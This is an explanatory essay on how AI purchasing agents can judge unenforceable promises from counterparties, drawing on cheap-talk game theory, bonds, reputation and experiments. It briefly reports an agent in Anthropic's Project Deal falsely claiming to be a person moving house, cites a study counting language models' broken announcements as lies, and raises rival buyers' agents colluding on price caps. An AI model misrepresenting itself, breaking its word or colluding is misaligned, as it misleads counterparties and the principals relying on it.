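# How AI agents should weigh unenforceable promises from other agents

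## What an unenforceable promise is and what an agent risks by relying on it

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and acts for a person or firm, called its principal. It writes messages, compares offers, places orders and sometimes pays. The other side of a deal, which may be another agent, a person or a firm, is called the counterparty. When two agents do business, much of what they tell each other consists of promises, such as "pay now and I will ship tomorrow". Often no court, platform or program will make the counterparty ship, so the agent deciding whether to pay needs a way to judge how much the promise should count.

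Thomas Hobbes described this problem in the seventeenth century, writing that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises*, 2008). He thought only a power strong enough to punish could change this. Trade between agents raises the problem again because agents may lack much of what people use to judge a stranger, such as a shop front, a face or a familiar name.

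### How agents come to exchange promises

AI agents already make deals over real goods. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long office marketplace in which agents built on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run whose deals were carried out, with no human stepping in once trading began. The agents only agreed on terms, so each deal began as a pair of promises about what two people would do later. The employees then brought the goods, including a snowboard and ping-pong balls, to the office and exchanged them. The exchanges went ahead, but they were between colleagues, who are especially likely to keep promises to each other.

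Firms have more at stake. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a typical case in which a purchasing agent discusses a substitute part with a supplier, and logistics and compliance agents may join in before anyone approves the order. Agents use common technical standards for such dealings. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists one for checkout (the Agentic Commerce Protocol), one for authorising payments (the Agent Payments Protocol) and one for dealings among agents, businesses and payment providers (the Universal Commerce Protocol). Standards like these make it easy for an agent to pay a stranger, and once it has paid, it relies on the stranger's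 promise to ship.

Agents also hand work to one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, or pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, an outside agent it has come to trust, or one it has never worked with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way and the other compensates it. If the compensation comes later, the agent that gave way is relying on a promise until then.

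### Promises, claims of fact and threats

Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* defines promising as voluntarily taking on an obligation by communicating the intention to do so. It adds that only the promisee, the party who receives the promise, can release the promisor from it. A buyer agent can recognise a promise as a message that commits the sender or its principal to some future act, without deciding whether software can owe anybody anything.

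A claim of fact works differently from a promise. The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. The two lists end up identical. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list. A shopper who was supposed to buy bacon can't fix his mistake that way, because his list was there to guide what he bought. "The goods are in our warehouse" is like the detective's list, and a buyer agent may be able to check it before paying. "I will ship tomorrow" is like the shopper's list, so until tomorrow the agent can only weigh evidence about how likely the shipment is.

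Searle notes that threats, like promises, express an intention to do something. They differ in whether the hearer wants it done. A linguistics teaching module from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, summarising Searle's conditions for a promise, gives "I promise I will hit you" as an example of something more like a threat. The difference matters to an agent in a negotiation because a buyer loses when a promise turns out to be empty but is relieved when a threat does.

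### Why nothing may compel the promisor

An unenforceable promise is one that no court, platform or mechanism will in practice compel the promisor to keep or to pay for breaking.

Sometimes the law does not recognise the promise. It may be too vague ("we will look after you on the next order"). The other side may give nothing in return for it, and English and American contract law does not normally enforce such promises. In Project Deal, for example, one agent offered another employee a free day with its principal's dog. The humans followed through, but the employee would have had a weak legal claim if they had not. Or the promise may be illegal. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility that purchasing agents for rival buyers agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Competition law generally forbids such agreements, so a court would not enforce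 one against a member that broke it.

Far more often, the promise is probably legally valid but the claim is still useless. The loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, as with $100, or the supplier may have vanished. The buyer may also be unable to prove what the agents agreed. *From Conversations to Commitments* points out that two firms can each hold a log of their own side of an exchange and still lack the evidence that connects them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that other parties can only treat an agent's assurances as "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one, because anyone can start an agent and shut it down at will. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the firm behind a disposable agent often remains, and a buyer that knows which firm it is may be able to sue it.

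The remaining possibility is that no technical mechanism makes the promisor keep its promise. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes one such mechanism. An agent that hires another to run a computation deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program checks the proof and releases the payment. Many promises cannot be enforced this way because a program cannot directly check whether they were kept, for example whether a crate arrived undamaged.

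A promise is enforceable if at least one way of enforcing it works, so the hard cases are those where none does. A promise that no court would consider can still be safe if a program holds the money, as can one with no technical backing if a known firm made it and the sum is worth suing over.

### Three ways a promise fails

An agent may make a promise it never intended to keep. On Searle's account, an insincere promise is still a promise because the speaker expresses an intention to keep it, whether or not they have that intention. The insincerity therefore may not show in the wording.

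A promisor may also make a promise sincerely and then change its mind, for example because a better offer arrives or its principal sends new instructions. Or it may have been unable to keep the promise from the start, like a supplier's agent that sells stock the warehouse does not have. A language model can promise something it is unable to do without meaning to deceive anyone. One agent in Project Deal apologised for a slow reply by explaining that it had been busy moving into its new place, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. Such an agent could as easily promise to deliver the goods in person.

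These failures look the same to the buyer, who does not receive the goods, but they call for different precautions. The prospect of a penalty may restrain a liar or a promisor with second thoughts, but it cannot supply goods the promisor does not have. Experiments do not always separate the failures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had language models play simple games in which each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. They counted any gap between announcement and move as a lie, and a second model then graded the player's written reasoning on a five-point scale, where phrases like "changing mind" score three and words like "betray" score four. The experimenters assigned the announcements, and every move was open to the player. The design can therefore show whether a model abandons an announced move, but not whether it makes promises it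 never intends to keep or has no means of keeping.

### A buyer asked to pay first

Suppose a buyer agent wants goods that are worth $130 to its principal. A supplier's agent asks for $100 in advance and promises to ship tomorrow. Supplying the goods would cost the supplier $80. If the buyer pays, it relies on the promise, which means acting on it in a way that leaves the buyer worse off if the supplier breaks it. The outcomes are shown below, along with those for a variant in which the buyer pays $20 now and owes $80 on delivery.

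| What happens | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer pays $100, supplier ships | +$30 | +$20 |
| Buyer pays $100, supplier does not ship | −$100 | +$100 |
| Buyer pays $20, supplier ships, buyer pays the other $80 | +$30 | +$20 |
| Buyer pays $20, supplier does not ship | −$20 | +$20 |
| Buyer pays $20, supplier ships, buyer never pays the rest | +$110 | −$60 |

Let *p* be the probability that the supplier ships. If the buyer pays $100 in advance, the buyer gains 30*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 100/130, or about 77%. This is the reliance threshold, the probability of performance above which relying on the promise brings an average gain. In general, it equals the loss if the promisor fails, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain if the promisor performs.

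The sociologist James Coleman reached the same condition in the early 1980s in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. He treated trust as a bet that is worth placing if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than the potential loss divided by the potential gain. In his leading example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from an Amsterdam yard. The manager arranged it in minutes, with nothing in writing. If the bank had stood to make, say, £2,000, the loan would have been worth the risk only if the chance of repayment was more than about 99%.

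A supplier that ships three times out of four falls short of the 77% threshold and would cost the buyer an average of $2.50 per deal. The threshold is higher if another supplier charges $120 but takes payment only on delivery. The buyer can then gain $10 safely, so prepaying the cheaper supplier makes sense only if its chance of shipping is above 110/130, or about 85%. Because the threshold depends on the deal and its alternatives, the same supplier can be worth relying on for one order but not the next. All this assumes, as Coleman's rule does, that the buyer is not particularly averse to risk. A principal whom the loss of $100 would ruin should require a higher probability.

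If the buyer pays only $20 in advance, it still stands to gain $30 but can lose only $20, so the chance of delivery it needs to break even drops to 20/50, or 40%. A supplier that ships three times out of four, which was a losing deal with full payment in advance, is now worth an average of $17.50 per deal to the buyer. But splitting the payment shifts risk to the supplier, which now spends $80 after receiving only $20 and must rely on the buyer's promise to pay the rest. The supplier gains $20 if the buyer pays and loses $60 if not, so it needs a 60/80, or 75%, chance of payment to break even.

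### The cost of trusting too little

An agent that never pays in advance will never lose $100 to a cheat, but it will also never earn $30 if every supplier insists on prepayment. When suppliers ship 90% of the time, each refusal costs the agent $17 on average, and the suppliers lose business too. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, models both errors, trusting the untrustworthy and failing to trust the trustworthy.

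People tend to underestimate how often strangers will honor their trust. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe experiments in which a participant could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, for whom it became $20. The stranger could then return $10 or keep everything, so passing the money on would pay off on average only if the chance of getting $10 back was above 50%. Participants' average estimate of that chance was 45% in one study and 59% in another, but 79% and 90% of the strangers, respectively, returned the money. Even at the lower rate, handing over $5 brought back $7.90 on average. More than half the participants handed it over, many against their own stated odds, which Dunning and colleagues attribute largely to a sense that one ought to trust. An agent that relied on the 45% estimate would have kept its $5 and ended up with less, on average, than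 the people in that study.

A laboratory experiment in which strangers have $20 between them is a poor model of dealing with online suppliers, some of whom are in business to cheat. But part of the lesson probably carries over. Too much distrust can go uncorrected for a long time, because a buyer finds out when it has paid a cheat but usually never learns what it missed by turning away an honest supplier.

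### Where the probability comes from

The Hambros manager described his decision as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity". James objects that Coleman's rule takes this quantity as given and does not explain how anyone arrives at it. Estimating it is most of the problem for a buyer agent facing an unfamiliar supplier.

There are five main answers. One is to ignore the words and ask what the supplier stands to gain or lose by shipping. Another is to judge the supplier by its past behavior. Some philosophers and experimenters hold that giving one's word matters in itself, so a promise deserves some weight even when the supplier's incentives and record give no evidence either way. Lawyers can point to doctrines that protect a party who reasonably relied on a promise, which would reduce the loss when the promisor fails to keep it. The last answer is to stop estimating whether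 the supplier will deliver and tie payment to performance in advance, through escrow (a third party or program that holds the money until the goods arrive) or another binding arrangement.

The choice among them depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is whether AI agents keep their promises when they would gain by breaking them. If they do, a promise alone is evidence that the agent will do what it said. The second is whether agents believe promises they should doubt. An agent that does will judge *p* badly, however good the method it has been told to use, so arrangements that do not depend on its judgement look better. The third is whether a penalty can reach an agent that broke its word, or the principal behind it. If none can, the threat of a damaged reputation or a legal claim gives the supplier little reason to ship.

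## The view that a promise is worth only what the incentives behind it are worth

Many game theorists would advise a buyer agent to disregard the supplier's promise and ask what the supplier gains by keeping it. In the prepayment example, once the supplier has the $100, it ends up $20 ahead if it ships and $100 ahead if it doesn't. It is therefore $80 better off breaking the promise, and having written "I will ship tomorrow" doesn't change either amount. If the supplier has nothing else at stake, the buyer should expect to receive nothing and should keep its money.

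Usually, though, the buyer cannot see what else the supplier has at stake. Some suppliers have a reputation to protect or a regular customer to keep, and others plan to disappear next week. The buyer has to guess which kind it is dealing with, and a promise could still be useful if it helped the buyer guess correctly.

### What a promise adds to what the buyer already believes

Suppose the buyer thinks that 60% of suppliers like this one would ship after taking the money (keepers) and that 40% would not (breakers). On those odds, prepaying loses $22 on average. The supplier now promises to ship. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the buyer's new belief:

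P(keeper, given the promise) = 0.6*k* / (0.6*k* + 0.4*b*)

Here *k* and *b* are the shares of keepers and breakers, respectively, who would make such a promise. If every supplier promises, both shares are 1 and the belief stays at 60%, below the 77% above which prepaying is profitable. If breakers promise only a third as often as keepers, the belief rises to 0.6/0.733, or about 82%, and prepaying earns the buyer about $6 on average.

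The calculation is easier in odds. A belief of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 that the supplier is a keeper, and the buyer needs odds of at least 100 to 30, or 3.3 to 1, to prepay. The promise therefore justifies prepaying only if keepers are at least 2.2 times as likely to make it as breakers. If another supplier offers the goods for $120 on delivery, the buyer needs odds of 5.5 to 1 to prepay the cheaper one, and a promise that keepers make three times as often as breakers is not enough.

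The disagreement is over the value of *b*, since nobody disputes the formula. A breaker loses nothing by making the promise and may gain $100, so it has no reason not to make it. It may even promise more firmly than an honest supplier that is unsure of its stock and writes "we hope to ship tomorrow". If all breakers make a firm promise and only 80% of keepers do, a firm promise lowers the buyer's belief that the supplier is a keeper from 60% to about 55%.

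So a promise makes the buyer more confident that it will be kept only if something discourages those who would break it from making it. Game theorists who study talk have mostly looked for what could discourage them.

### When free words are credible

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin asked when a listener should believe a speaker who can lie without penalty. They argued that what such a speaker says can still be informative. In one of their examples, a firm called Rayco is deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she wants Rayco to know her true ability, so Rayco can simply ask her, even though she could lie without penalty. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and asking her is pointless.

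Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to what people say they are going to do. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Both tests are easy to pass when two people only want to coordinate. Susan and Roberto are leaving work in separate cars and want to eat together. If they have just two restaurants to choose from, both equally good, their payoffs are as follows, with Susan's first in each cell.

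| | Roberto goes to Eatery 1 | Roberto goes to Eatery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan goes to Eatery 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Susan goes to Eatery 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she wants to go there too. If she were heading for Eatery 1, she would not want him to think she was going to Eatery 2. So Roberto can believe her even though nothing binds her to do what she says.

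The Prisoner's Dilemma is at the other extreme. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which each partner chooses how hard to work.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever Roberto does, Susan gets one more point by slacking. Her promise to work hard is not self-committing, because she prefers to slack even if he believes her. It is not self-signalling either, because she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do. The same reasoning applies to him, so they both slack and get 6 points each instead of the 7 each they would get if they both worked hard.

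The supplier's promise in the prepayment example also fails both tests. Once paid, the supplier earns more by not shipping, and it wants the buyer to believe the promise whether or not it plans to ship. Suppose instead that the buyer pays $10 now and $90 on delivery. A supplier that ships still makes $20, provided the buyer pays the rest, while one that does not ship keeps only $10, so the promise is now self-committing. (With the $20 deposit considered earlier, the supplier makes $20 either way, so that promise is borderline.) Even with the $10 deposit, the promise is not self-signalling, because a supplier with an empty warehouse would also want the buyer to believe it and pay the deposit.

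Farrell and Rabin assume a ruthless speaker who tells the truth only when it benefits him, although they remark that real people seem to lie less than that. How well their assumption fits AI agents therefore depends largely on how the agents behave, which needs to be tested by experiments on the agents themselves.

### Aumann's hunters

In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann used a version of the Stag Hunt to examine how a listener should treat a promise that is self-committing but not self-signalling. In Farrell and Rabin's telling, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching rabbits alone. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

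| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If each expects the other to hunt stag, neither has a reason to switch. But compared with catching rabbits, hunting stag earns Calliope one more point if Artemis joins her and seven fewer if Artemis does not. By the same rule as for the buyer, she needs to be at least 7/8, or 87.5%, sure that Artemis will join her.

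Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. Aumann pointed out that she would like Calliope to believe this even if she is going after rabbits, because she then catches 8 rabbits instead of 7. He concluded that, since she would say the same thing in either case, an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would still help the hunters.

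Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 participants in Barcelona. In each round, a randomly chosen member of an anonymous pair marked a slip of paper to show which move they intended to play, and then both players chose. Charness used three sets of Stag Hunt payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. Both players chose stag 86% of the time with a message and 16% of the time without one.

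This result counts against Aumann's argument, and it also shows an effect that the Bayesian calculation leaves out. That calculation treats suppliers as keepers or breakers before they promise anything, so a promise can only help the buyer tell them apart. In Charness's Stag Hunts, the messages did little to distinguish senders who would choose stag from those who wouldn't. About 91% of all senders chose stag, compared with 94% of those who had announced it. The messages had a larger effect on behaviour, since only about a third of all choices were for stag without them. It seems that senders expected their partners to believe them, and that this made stag the better choice for the senders too. A self-committing promise can therefore help bring about the action it promises.

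But the effect was fragile. Joseph Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument would be stronger if the speaker settled on a move before choosing what to say. When Charness had senders do this, the rate of successful stag hunts fell to 38%. The rate varied enormously between groups, with some hunting stag almost every time and others giving up on it. Charness also describes another team's experiment in which both players sent messages. They announced stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. An AI agent may often resemble the sender who has already decided. If its principal has instructed it to collect deposits and ship nothing, the buyer's trust will not give it a reason to ship anything.

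As a check, Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same slips of paper. Senders announced that they would cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and did so in 7 of those 71. In the other 19 rounds they announced that they would not cooperate, but they cooperated in 2. Senders who cooperated had promised to do so 78% of the time (*k*), and senders who did not cooperate had promised it 79% of the time (*b*). The promise was worth nothing as evidence, as the theory predicts, and receivers cooperated in only 6 of the 71 rounds in which they were promised cooperation. The extra reward for betraying a cooperative partner was 30 pesetas, about 20 US cents at the time.

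The prepayment promise has the same incentives as Charness's Prisoner's Dilemma, so his results support the sceptical advice for that deal, but not for every unenforceable promise. A buyer agent that ignored a supplier's word in a deal structured like a Stag Hunt would have done badly among his subjects in Barcelona.

### When interests conflict only a little

In the cases so far, the speaker either wanted the listener to know the truth or had no reason to tell it. Many dealings fall in between. For example, a supplier may want a buyer to order somewhat more than is good for the buyer, but not far more, because a buyer with too much stock will send it back.

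*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this situation. A sender knows a fact, and a receiver who does not know it chooses an action that matters to both. Crawford and Sobel found that when the sender's and receiver's interests differ, the sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the fact falls in, not the exact fact.

In the simplest case, the supplier knows the quality of a batch, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the order size, measured on the same scale, to equal the quality. The supplier wants it to be 0.05 larger, a gap that economists call the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the one it wants. If the buyer believed the exact figures the supplier reported, the supplier would add 0.05 to each. The buyer would learn to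 subtract 0.05, the supplier would then add 0.10, and soon the buyer could learn nothing from exact figures.

Suppose instead that the supplier can only call a batch "poor", "fair" or "good", and the buyer responds to each word with an order that matches the average quality in that range. At the boundary between two ranges, the supplier must be indifferent between the two orders it could get. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that this condition makes each range longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which comes to 0.2 in this example. If the lowest range has length *x*, the three lengths are *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *x* is 0.133 and the cut-offs are at 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth range is impossible, because four lengths that grow by 0.2 add up to at least 1.2.

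If a batch has quality 0.10, the supplier would like an order of 0.15. If the supplier says "poor", the buyer orders 0.067, which is 0.083 less than the supplier wants. If it says "fair", the buyer orders 0.30, which is 0.15 more. The supplier would like to exaggerate slightly, but "fair" exaggerates too much, so it truthfully says "poor". Even with only three words to choose from, the supplier's reports remove about four fifths of the buyer's average squared error, compared with ordering without any report.

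The number of usable words falls as the conflict of interest grows. By Jain and Roy's formula, a bias below 1/12 allows three and a bias below 1/4 allows two. Above 1/4, nothing the supplier says about the batch can help the buyer. These limits apply to senders who always exploit the listener's trust, which language models in the supplier's position do not seem to do. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found that the models revealed far more than the theory allows.

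Crawford and Sobel's model is about facts that the speaker already knows. It has no later stage at which the speaker could keep or break its word, so its cut-offs don't measure how far to trust a promise. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) accordingly treats the sharing of private information as separate from promises and threats.

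The model does apply directly to claims about what the promisor is able to do, which many promises contain. A supplier that is paid on delivery and wants to avoid a wasted trip has interests close to the buyer's, so its estimate of when it can ship deserves some belief, probably more if it says "this week" than if it says "Tuesday at 10:15". But a supplier that has asked for full payment in advance wants the money whether or not it has stock, just as Sally wanted the better-paid job whatever her ability. Its assurance about stock is therefore worth no more than its assurance about shipping.

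### Signals that cost something

When words alone cannot show which agents will keep their promises, an act that takes substantial effort or resources sometimes can. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic account in 1973, using education as his example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if a degree takes less effort for able people than for others, then at some level of difficulty only able people will find it worth getting. The degree could then identify able workers even if it taught them nothing useful.

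People often sum this up by saying that a signal must be costly, but cost alone does not help the buyer here. Suppose it refuses to deal with any supplier that has not spent $50 on a professional website. An honest supplier stands to make $20 from the deal and will not spend $50 to get it. A cheat stands to make $100 and will. Any expense that falls equally on both drives out the honest supplier first, because the cheat has more to gain from a trusting buyer. Wasting money in public can work in other settings. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that it can extend what talk conveys in Crawford and Sobel's model, a result on which Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, built. In a one-off prepayment, a useful signal has to cost a keeper less than $20 and a breaker more than $100. (A website makes more sense as a signal if the supplier expects to spread its cost over many sales, but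 then it is the prospect of repeated dealing that keeps the supplier honest.)

A few acts come close to showing that a supplier will deliver. Letting an inspector count the stock takes an hour of someone's time if the supplier has the goods, while a supplier without them would have to rent or borrow some. But the inspection shows only that the goods exist, and a supplier with a full warehouse still gains $80 by keeping them.

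Thomas Schelling considered the problem from the promiser's side. The Nobel Prize's background paper (2005) credits his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with turning attention from games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to situations that mix common and conflicting interests. The prepayment deal mixes them because both sides gain from trade, but the supplier gains more from theft. Schelling noticed that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. The supplier owes nothing if the buyer ignores its promise, but if the buyer believes it and pays, the supplier faces an $80 bill and is tempted to break its word.

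Schelling concluded that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. He pointed out that companies' right to be sued allows them to borrow and sign contracts, since nobody would rely on a company that couldn't be held to its commitments. On this view, unenforceable promises harm an honest supplier as much as the buyer. The supplier would willingly accept a penalty for breaking its promise if that won the order.

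### Hostages and bonds

Rulers once handed over relatives to guarantee that they would keep a treaty. In a 1983 article on using hostages to support exchange, Oliver Williamson argued that firms do something similar when they put up assets they will lose if they back out of a deal. The simplest modern hostage is a bond, which is money or another asset that the promisor forfeits if someone finds that it broke its promise.

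For keeping a promise to be at least as profitable as breaking it, the bond must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, assuming an honest supplier always gets its bond back. In the prepayment example, a supplier that ships makes $20, while one that keeps the money and the goods makes $100 before any loss of the bond, so the gain from cheating is $80. If whoever judges the matter detects a broken promise 80% of the time, the bond must be at least $100. If the chance of detection is only 50%, the minimum is $160.

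Williamson distinguished two functions of a hostage, deterring cheating and screening out cheats, and in this example they require bonds of different sizes. The $100 bond is enough to deter a supplier that has the goods, because it no longer gains by holding them back. A supplier that has no goods and never will can only choose between cheating and staying away, and with a $100 bond it still expects to make $20 by taking the buyer's money. Screening out such suppliers before the deal begins requires a bond of more than $125, the amount at which cheating earns nothing on average. A smaller bond might be enough in a market where other buyers ask for none, because cheats would go to those buyers instead.

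Unlike the website, a bond also costs an honest supplier much less than it costs a cheat. If an honest supplier leaves $125 on deposit for a week and could otherwise have earned 10% a year on it, the bond costs it about 24 cents. It costs a cheat $100 on average. An offer to post the bond is therefore good evidence that a supplier is honest. A refusal may be evidence that it isn't, though some honest suppliers won't have the cash.

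Even so, a $125 bond does little to prevent careless promises. A supplier that is unsure of its stock can promise anyway, since it makes $20 if the goods turn up and breaks even on average if they do not. With a $150 bond, it would lose an average of $20 each time it failed to deliver, so it would promise only if it thought it was more likely than not to deliver. The buyer needs the supplier to be at least 77% sure, and the bond would have to be about $208 to deter promises made with less confidence than that.

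These sums assume that honest suppliers never lose their bonds by mistake. If the judge wrongly finds against 5% of the suppliers that shipped, the bond needed for deterrence rises to about $107, and an honest supplier loses an average of $5.33 of its $20 profit. If the judge wrongly finds against more than 16% of them, no bond works, because any bond large enough to deter cheating also takes away the honest supplier's entire profit. An error rate of one in six is plausible for promises that are hard to judge, such as "we will give your order priority".

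Williamson also worried about the party who holds the hostage. If the buyer receives the forfeited bond, then with a $100 bond and 80% detection it recovers $80 on average when the supplier fails to ship, so it can afford to prepay a supplier that is only 40% likely to perform. But the buyer now also has a reason to claim that the goods never came. Williamson advised choosing a hostage that matters to the giver and is of little use to the holder. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. Cash is a poor hostage by this standard, which is one reason to have a third party hold it.

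A bond that works makes the promise enforceable, so the buyer no longer relies on the supplier's word. Defenders of the incentive view would readily accept this. They think a promise gets all its value from the incentives behind it, and that an agent should focus on finding out what those incentives are.

### What happens when writing costs nothing

Many signals, such as a careful reply that shows the sender has read the request, require more of the sender than mere words but less than a forfeitable bond. Language models have made many of these signals almost effortless, and there is now good evidence of the effect from hiring.

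Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal along with their price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a one standard deviation increase in tailoring raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67. Employers had reason to prefer tailored proposals, because workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

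In the later data, from spring 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job well. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the best tailored tended to be those workers had spent the least time on. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs than before, and the least able fifth got 14% more.

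Those last figures come from a model of the market. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened on the same platform when the AI tool launched in April 2023, using jobs in internet marketing and the programming language PHP. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as one would expect, because employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' track records instead, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. The paper found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, at least in the first months. Employers may have made do with track records in place of tailored letters, although that does little to help newcomers who have no record.

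Before language models, workers spent surprisingly little time on the old signal, an average of about a minute and a half per application. But each job had about 29 applicants and at most one winner, so a typical worker spent some 43 minutes reading and writing for every job won, which seems more likely to put off a bad worker than a minute and a half.

Neither team studied promises, and a proposal reveals a worker's effort or ability but not whether a supplier will steal. Still, it seems clear enough that a buyer agent should no longer give weight to polish. A polished message used to be weak evidence that somebody had taken trouble over the order, but a supplier's agent can now produce a shipping schedule, a polite answer to every question and a warm assurance of long-term partnership in seconds, whether or not a warehouse exists. In terms of the Bayesian sum, *b* has moved closer to *k*.

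### Why the theory cannot say which talk to believe

The game theorists' account has an awkward gap. In every game with free messages, one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) is for everyone to ignore every message. If Roberto ignores what Susan says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this babbling, and it is possible even though Susan and Roberto have every reason to understand each other.

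The usual tools for discarding implausible equilibria do not rule out babbling. Many of them depend on what a listener would conclude from a message that nobody was expected to send. As Blume and colleagues explain, when messages are free, a babbling speaker may already be using all of them, so no message comes as a surprise. There are often several other equilibria. With a bias of 1/20, the supplier and the buyer could settle on three words, two or none, and Crawford and Sobel's equations do not determine which. Jain and Roy assume that the parties use as many words as they can, which both sides prefer, but admit that their results fail if the parties babble.

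Farrell and Rabin answer by appealing to ordinary life. Susan and Roberto share a language, so when she says "Eatery 2", he knows what the words mean and only has to consider whether she has a reason to mislead him. One could insist that her words might mean anything, they write, but "people who think like that tend to eat alone". They are surely right about people, and probably also about AI agents that learned from human writing. But this is an observation about how speakers behave, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

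This gap does very little damage to the incentive view in the case of the prepayment promise. When those who would keep the promise and those who would break it both want the buyer to believe them, and neither gives up anything by promising, their promises carry no information in any equilibrium, whatever language they share. The gap matters where interests partly agree, as in the Stag Hunt or in talk about a delivery date. In these cases, incentives set an upper limit on what the buyer can learn from words, but how close the parties get to that limit depends on habits that aren't part of the payoffs.

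In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) examined millions of online exchanges between buyers and sellers. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers that were 8% to 12% lower than others but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will take less in return for a quick sale. A patient seller has no reason to copy them, because a round number would attract low offers, so the signal stays honest although it costs nothing to send. Game theory can explain why this convention works once it exists, but a buyer could not have used it to predict that $300 would mean "in a hurry" and $297 would not. Somebody had to look at what sellers did after they named their price.

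## The view that an agent should go by the other side's record

A buyer agent that learns nothing from a supplier's promise can still check whether the supplier kept its earlier ones. That record is evidence of how the supplier behaves, and the supplier may also keep its promises in order to protect it. However, a firm with a perfect record has no reason to protect it if the firm is about to close, and a newcomer that hopes for years of business has a strong reason to ship before it has any record.

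### When future business keeps a supplier honest

Suppose the buyer and the supplier expect to repeat the prepayment deal, and the buyer will never prepay again if the supplier once fails to ship. Cheating gains the supplier $80 today but costs it the $20 it would have made on every later order. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of profit on the next order is worth to the supplier today, allowing for the wait and for the chance that the next order never comes. The later orders are worth 20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ and so on, which adds up to 20δ/(1 − δ). Shipping is at least as profitable as cheating if

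80 ≤ 20δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.8

When orders come weekly, interest hardly matters, so a factor of 0.8 means an 80% chance after each order that another will follow. The supplier can then expect four more orders on average, and four profits of $20 just cover the $80. A supplier that expects only three more orders gains more by taking the money.

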